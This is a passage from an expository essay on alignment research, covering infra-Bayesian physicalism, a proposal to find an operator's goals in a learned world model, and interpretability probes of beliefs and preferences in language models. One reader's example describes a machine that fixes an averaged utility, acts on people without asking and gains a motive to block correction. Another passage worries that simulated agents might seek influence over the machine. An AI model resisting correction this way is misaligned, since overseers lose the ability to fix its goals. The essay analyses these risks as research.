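Another reply is that nobody can be certain what follows death, because the agent has never died before. Someone who would choose death over pain could then be a monotone agent who expects something better afterwards. This seems strained, since many people who make that choice are confident that nothing follows.

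A third possibility is to accept the principle and its odd consequences. Kosoy and Appel argue that an AI that served someone under this principle would usually still choose well, and would go wrong mainly when the only alternative to destruction was something even worse. But they also describe a problem that could arise more easily, in which an AI that serves both Alice and Bob creates a separate world for each of them. If Alice's world contained mistreated copies of Bob, the AI could not count this as a reason against creating that world. A year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew of involved accepting something philosophically strange.

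### A version that can rule programs out

Ogren presents a revision, with mathematics by Kosoy, that removes the restriction. It begins with beliefs about which programs run and what they output, and sets aside the physical state. Such a belief is a set Θ of contributions on pairs (y, α) that meets two conditions. The true outputs y must be in α, and if we change y to any other member of α, the result must also be in Θ. So nobody can be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something has calculated it. Also, if one program runs only when another returns 0, the universe must run the other program to determine whether the first one runs.

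To get such beliefs from physics, Ogren defines a conservative bridge transform and calls the original one liberal. The conservative transform starts with the contributions in Br(Θ) that leave as much open as they can, so that as few programs as possible run. It then adds whatever the conditions above require, along with the mixtures. In effect, a program runs only if the hypothesis requires it to.

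In the bulb example, the program's probability of running is now 0.7, whereas the liberal transform allowed any value from 0.7 to 1. For an agent that wants the program not to run, the highest expected loss is therefore 0.7 instead of 1. Disconnecting the program from the bulb reduces the loss to 0, so the agent now has a reason to do it. The vet's goal can also be expressed, and a selfish agent with many copies no longer has to judge its situation by the luckiest copy.

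The drawback is that more information can now overturn an earlier conclusion. In a footnote, Ogren gives an example with only one possible physical state, where nobody knows whether a program outputs 1 or 2. An observer using the conservative transform confidently concludes that the program isn't running, but after learning that the output is 1, concludes that the program is running.

The machine with the coin has the same problem. If an observer describes only the bulb, the conservative transform rules out that the program is running, even though a description that includes the coin proves that it is. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning for this reason. Such an error could be serious for someone searching a world model. If the model described a person's head only by its temperature, the conservative transform would rule out that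 a mind was running there, while the liberal one would leave the question open.

The liberal transform is safer for a search that must not overlook anyone, while the conservative one is better for describing what people want. Ogren suggests looking for a short list of properties that only one transform satisfies, which might show whether either is the right one.

### Quantum physics and learning

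A hypothesis about the real world would also have to include quantum mechanics, where a system doesn't have a definite value for every measurable quantity. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the theory to quantum mechanics, though it calls the framework somewhat tentative. Kosoy told Filan that the hypothesis uses the standard quantum probabilities for each measurable quantity separately and leaves the correlations between quantities completely open. Under monotonicity, the worst case is the one with the fewest programs running, and Kosoy believes this case reproduces the usual predictions. When they spoke, she had worked out the details only for some simple cases.

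No one has shown how well a physicalist agent can learn which hypothesis is true, which Ogren calls the biggest remaining gap. Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning for such agents, in which the agent first runs experiments on a computer and then writes a program to control its actions. The agent can learn mathematical facts this way, but Kosoy doesn't expect it to learn the physics of its world in general, because a single bad experiment may do irreversible damage. She also thinks that under this definition an agent still can't learn with confidence that a program isn't running, though it can learn with confidence that one is.

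## Looking for a person in a learned world model

The bridge transform needs a hypothesis that specifies how physical states depend on programs. A machine that has learned about the world from data usually has no such explicit hypothesis, only a neural network whose numerical weights turn past observations into predictions. *Finding Goals in the World Model* tries to apply Kosoy's ideas to such a machine. Jeremy, Thomas and James wrote it in 2022 on a training programme under John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment. They want to find a particular person inside the network and work out what that person wants, and they describe their version as much less rigorous than Kosoy's.

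### A predictor and a search

The assumed machine is like EfficientZero, a program that learns to play video games, but with a much larger world model and a better search. The world model takes in observations, keeps an internal state for each time step and predicts later observations. Its training rewards only accurate prediction. A separate, hand-written search goes through sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict the result of each, and picks the sequence whose predicted future has the highest utility. Learned shortcuts speed this up by predicting what the full search would choose.

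The search needs a utility function, and the plan is to use that of the operator, the one person the machine serves. A program that the three researchers call the Agentometer looks for policies in the world model, and a recognition program picks out those that look like the operator's. Together, these two programs give each policy a probability of being the one the operator follows. Another program, the Utiliscope, turns these probabilities into probabilities for the operator's possible utility functions. The search then uses the result as its goal, and this result should improve as the world model learns more.

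This machine's evidence is whatever its world model has learned about how the operator would act, including from other people, psychology or moral philosophy. Unlike Hibbard's machine, it never prompts the operator for ratings.

The Utiliscope weighs simplicity against g, the measure of how few policies would do as well:

P(U | world model) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) · Σ P(π | world model) · 2^(g(π | U))

The sum runs over the policies π that the operator might be following. Suppose the operator, Ann, takes the bus whenever it runs. The world model assigns a 75% probability to her walking to work if the bus were cancelled, and 25% to her going home. Her goal may be to get to work, which takes 8 bits to describe, or just to ride the bus, which takes 6. One policy in 1,024 gets her to work as reliably as walking when the bus is cancelled, and one in 64 gets her there as reliably as going home when it is cancelled.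 One in 32 rides the bus as often as she does. Getting to work then has a weight of 2^(−8) × (0.75 × 1,024 + 0.25 × 64), or about 3.1, and riding the bus has a weight of 2^(−6) × 32, or 0.5. The odds are about 6 to 1 that she wants to get to work.

If the model assigned probability 1 to Ann going home, the odds would be 2 to 1 for riding the bus. The answer depends on what she would do on a day that may never have happened, so the method needs a world model, not just a record of her behaviour.

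The formula follows from Bayes' rule if we treat the operator's competence as already observed, with a likelihood proportional to 2^g. The three researchers add that a realistic likelihood should rise quickly with g and then fall beyond some point, because people are intelligent but not perfect.

They also programmed a small example, with short lists of possible utility functions, policies and environments. Its agent was Cartesian, so they tested the formula without having to find the agent first.

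### Listing the computations in a network

Getting the probabilities of the operator's policies requires a list of the computations the network performs, and the three researchers say it is unclear how to make one even in principle. In reply to a reader, one of them considers searching through subnetworks, or through pairs of regions in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction). Presumably one region would hold a candidate's inputs and the other its outputs. Neither search is practical as it stands, since a network of only 1,000 units has 2^1000 subsets, or about 10^301. The hope is that researchers can find shortcuts once they know what form a computation takes in a network.

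They would also have to replace the operator's policy in the model with another, because g compares the operator with other policies in the same situations. On the Life grid, an observer can do this by overwriting the cells that carry a candidate's output. In a network, the weights that help predict Ann's next move may also help predict her neighbour's, in which case changing them would spoil both predictions. The network may not contain her policy as a separate part. It could predict that she will arrive at nine from her usual arrival time, without computing anything like a decision.

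Another option is to change the network's design or training so that the network has to represent agents in a known place. The three researchers mention this only as a possibility. They also leave open how much of the future a utility function should cover. A function over the whole life of the universe seems hard to implement, while one over a few moments can't express much of what people care about.

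### Chess programs, evolution and other finds

The three researchers worry that even a working Agentometer might find chess programs, evolution or thermometers instead of a person, which would have simpler goals than a person's and higher values of g. Thermometers seem the smallest problem, since a simplicity baseline gives such simple devices only a few bits. Chess programs and evolution are a bigger problem because they are good at something, and nothing in the formula favours a person over them. The recognition program would have to exclude all three. Kosoy's PreDCA also requires that the agent could have prevented the AI's existence, which would remove most chess programs, though arguably not evolution.

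A model that predicts people well has to model agents, and the Agentometer runs many more while it compares them. Some of these agents might try to gain influence over the machine. The learned shortcuts in the search might also develop their own goals. But the Agentometer could also check the world model's picture of the machine for unwanted agents.

One reader objected that nearly all the difficulty lies in the Agentometer. If it can output complete policies that can be run and replaced, one could check which set of preferences becomes active when the operator appears on camera, and would hardly need the formula. The reply was that g lets the Agentometer be much cruder. It can return thousands of computations, most of them non-agents or parts of agents, and g will sort them. Because g measures success rather than structure, it should also work when the network's concepts are nothing like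 ours. This is a fair defence of the formula, but g can only pick out the operator if the operator's policy is among the candidates, and nobody knew how to put it there.

A second reader would rather model people the way they want to be modelled, since a person might reject the highest-scoring description. One of the three liked the idea, but neither that person nor the second reader could say how to formalize it.

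A third objection is that the search may average over its uncertainty about what people want and fix the result as its goal. In a simplified version of the reader's example, a machine is considering whether to put people into permanent, unconscious bliss. It thinks there is a 60% chance that they want this. Bliss is worth 100 if they do and −100 if they don't, and leaving them alone is worth 0. Going ahead has an expected value of 20, while asking first and doing as they say has an expected value of 60. But if the machine has fixed its utility function at the current average, bliss is worth 20 whatever they answer. Asking is then worth only 0.6 × 20 = 12, so the machine goes ahead. It also has a reason to stop anyone from correcting its utility function. The reader suggests giving the search a pointer to the operator's values in the world model, so that the goal changes as the model learns.

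The three researchers changed their minds about several things while working on the proposal. Jeremy had thought that unintended goals inside the machine's parts were a side issue for this design, but came to see them as its main problem. He also decided that the key difficulty was finding and replacing agents, or even just computations, in the world model. Thomas concluded that a machine like EfficientZero was unlikely to reach human-level intelligence, and expected a powerful search to develop inside a single trained network instead. His change matters most for the proposal as a whole, because a single network may have no separate place for the operator's utility function. James wanted more experiments and had come to see the choice of priors as a big issue.

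### Telling a mistake from a preference

Another reader asked whether Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits the method. They show that any reward function fits a person's behaviour if we pair it with the right planner (a rule for turning rewards into actions), because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. So a machine with complete knowledge of someone's behaviour but no assumptions about their planner can't rule out any goal. Whatever it does for them may lose at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

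Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest split of behaviour into a planner and a reward fails. First, some absurd splits take only a few more bits to describe than the behaviour itself. Examples are the imitation goal, and a planner that ignores the reward paired with a reward that is always zero. Second, a sensible split should be longer, since it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible split would have to specify how much of each price was due to this bias, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views of what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and even within the same person from day to day.

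The second step is only a conjecture, and it seems weaker than the first. If people act by planning for goals, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour may consist of a planner and a goal. The absurd splits would then have to contain the sensible one, which would make them slightly longer. But simplicity still can't rule out the opposite goal, with the planner reversed to match.

The 2022 formula also assumes that people are fairly competent. In this table, a person's behaviour takes 60 bits to describe and the baseline for g is a simplicity prior. The other figures are invented.

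| Proposed goal | g | K(U) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's real goal | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| Nothing matters | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Do exactly what this person does | 60 | 65 | −5 |
| The opposite of the real goal | 0 | 21 | −21 |

The person's real goal has by far the highest g. If nothing matters, every policy does equally well, so g is zero. The opposite goal has the lowest g, because almost any policy would serve it better than this person's does. Assuming competence therefore answers Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, but it is a normative assumption, as they said any answer would have to be.

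A person's goal is harder to infer when they keep making the same mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She may want to finish on time and be bad at estimating, or she may enjoy long nights of writing. The three researchers expect a lower g to explain such failings better than a goal with exceptions in it. That works for a single mistake but can fail for repeated ones. Suppose the exception "except that she likes to be late" adds 12 bits to the goal, and the baseline draws each choice independently, so that every missed deadline adds one bit to g under the goal with the exception and none under the goal without it. The two goals are level after 12 missed deadlines. After 20, the goal with the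 exception is ahead by 256 to 1, even if she wants to finish on time.

With a simplicity baseline, the lead stops growing because the short rule "always start too late" covers every missed deadline. But that rule is about as long as the exception, so the two goals score about the same. Making the likelihood fall for very high g would help, since a goal that turns every failure into a success makes the student look too competent, but someone would then have to decide how competent people are.

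One of the three researchers told the reader that their assumption is close to two assumptions made by Shah and colleagues: that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, and that the person's planning is close to optimal. Shah and colleagues tested these on 12 kinds of simulated agent in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some agents planned perfectly, others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or overcautious, and each kind also had a noisy version. A neural network used 8,000 examples of the agents' behaviour to learn how they planned and what they wanted. The score was the share of the maximum reward that one could collect by planning for the inferred goal.

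| How the method treated the agents' planning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learned it, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it, with no such start | 2.6% |
| Assumed it was perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumed random errors, with better actions more likely | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks where the goals were known | 89.5% |

Learning failed almost completely without the near-optimal start, so the results depend mostly on assuming competence. Assuming too much competence also hurt performance. The method that assumed perfect planning scored only 8.5% on agents that were merely noisy. The last row suggests another approach, which is to study people first on tasks where we already know what they want. However, all the agents were simulated, and Shah and colleagues found that using a neural network as the planner lowered performance more than learning the biases raised it. For perfect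 agents, an exact planner scored 98.1%, about ten points more than the networks.

People also get better at things. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching someone who is still learning what works, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If we know only that the viewer's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, we can learn their best choice by predicting that they will like whatever they picked last. But the researchers prove that no method can reliably recover the full reward function. If the viewer settles on thrillers, we can tell that they like thrillers best, but not whether they like comedies almost as much or can't stand them.

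The full function can be recovered if the viewer's errors follow a known pattern. For example, if the viewer's choices follow MEG's model with β equal to 1, a viewer who settles into choosing thrillers eight times as often as comedies values thrillers more by ln 8, or about 2.1. This matters for the 2022 design because it would search for plans that no person had thought of. If the operator's favourite option isn't available, the search has to compare the others, and the choices of a perfectly competent operator may not show how they compare.

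Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside a person might show what they want when their behaviour can't. They write two short programs for Alice, the poker player who wants either the money or for Bob to win. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the programs can see which Alice wants the money. But this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain or a neural network aren't labelled.

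### Beliefs inside language models

Researchers have since learned a good deal about how networks represent the agents they model, mostly by studying language models. The simplest method is to train a probe on the activations. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, stories about characters with false beliefs. Probes could decode the character's belief separately from what the reader knew to be true. According to the survey, such representations improve in larger models, but the representation of someone else's belief remains less stable than that of the facts and can shift with irrelevant changes in wording. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar separation of perspectives and beliefs in a model that watches videos.

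A probe may succeed without having found anything the network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe that is meant to detect parts of speech but responds to how common a word is. Even if the probe has found the right property, later layers may not use it. Ruling this out requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama-3-70B and two other models track characters' beliefs. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. For each experiment, they chose 80 cases that the model answered correctly. They ran the model on two versions of a story, copied activations from one run into the other, and recorded the new answer.

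Suppose that in the first story Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee, and the question is about Carla's cup. In the second story Carla comes first and pours tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last word of the prompt from the second run into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from coffee to tea in all 80 cases, so by then the activations held the drink itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to beer, which is wrong for both stories. The activations in those layers seem to hold only a pointer meaning "the drink mentioned first", which leads to tea in the second story but beer in the first.

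The model therefore tags characters, containers and drinks by the order in which they appear, and looks up the drink when it needs it to answer a question. If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, another link gives Bob access to what Carla knows. Copying that link into a story where Bob can't see Carla changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink.

Prakash and colleagues altered what one character believed and the model's answer changed to match, which is a small version of the replacement that the 2022 design needs. But they wrote the stories, knew that each had two characters, and worked out the likely mechanism before they looked for it. The characters also have hardly any goals. To answer these questions, the model has to track who saw what, but it never has to compute what anyone would do next.

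### Preferences inside language models

The best evidence on goals comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to do. They used many of these choices to calculate a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained a probe to predict it from the model's activations. On new tasks, the correlation between prediction and utility was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and it stayed above 0.83 on topics absent from the probe's training data.

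They then added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on which task they favoured. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

Scores along the same direction also changed with the character the model was playing. When Gemma played its usual helpful assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones on the same topics. When Gilg and colleagues told it to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. A probe given only a separate model's representation of the text still scored the harmless tasks higher, so the wording of the conversation doesn't seem to explain the reversal.

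This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read goals from a network, because one direction seems to represent "good, for whoever is acting now". Gilg and colleagues tested seven characters, and in all 42 pairings a probe trained on one character predicted the other's preferences better than assuming that the two agreed. But the predictions can be poor. For the evil character, the probe trained on the assistant reached a correlation of 0.24, which explains only about 6% of the variation in preferences. The researchers also had to specify which character the model was playing, and they derived the utilities from its choices, which again assumes that it prefers what it chooses.

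The model was also acting as these characters. A world model would have to represent the goals of people it only observes, perhaps several at once, and the experiment doesn't show that it would use the same direction for them.

The timing of a probe can also affect what it finds. Arghal and colleagues probed their maze-solving model before and after it reasoned about its next move. Before the reasoning, its activations held a broader picture of the maze and plans several moves long. Afterwards, they held mostly information about the next move. Someone who probed the model only afterwards would have found much less evidence of where it was heading beyond that move.

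Changing activations isn't always reliable either. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the effects depend heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the prompt, and a change that improves one behaviour can disturb another. In Gemma, the probe read preferences best at layer 32, but changing preferences worked best at layer 23.

### From known agents to unknown ones

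All of these experiments started with agents that the researchers already knew about. A probe needs labeled examples, such as stories annotated with each character's beliefs, and the maze experiment gave the model its goal in the prompt. The experiments are closest to the first reader's suggestion of watching what becomes active when the operator is on camera. That method might well find the operator, whose face the designers know, without searching through 10^301 subnetworks, but it wouldn't find an agent that nobody had thought to look for.

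The tags that Prakash and colleagues found suggest one way to do without a list. If a network tags everything it keeps track of, an observer could collect the tags first and then check which ones come with beliefs and preferences. The second step would be the hard one, because the cups in these stories also have tags.
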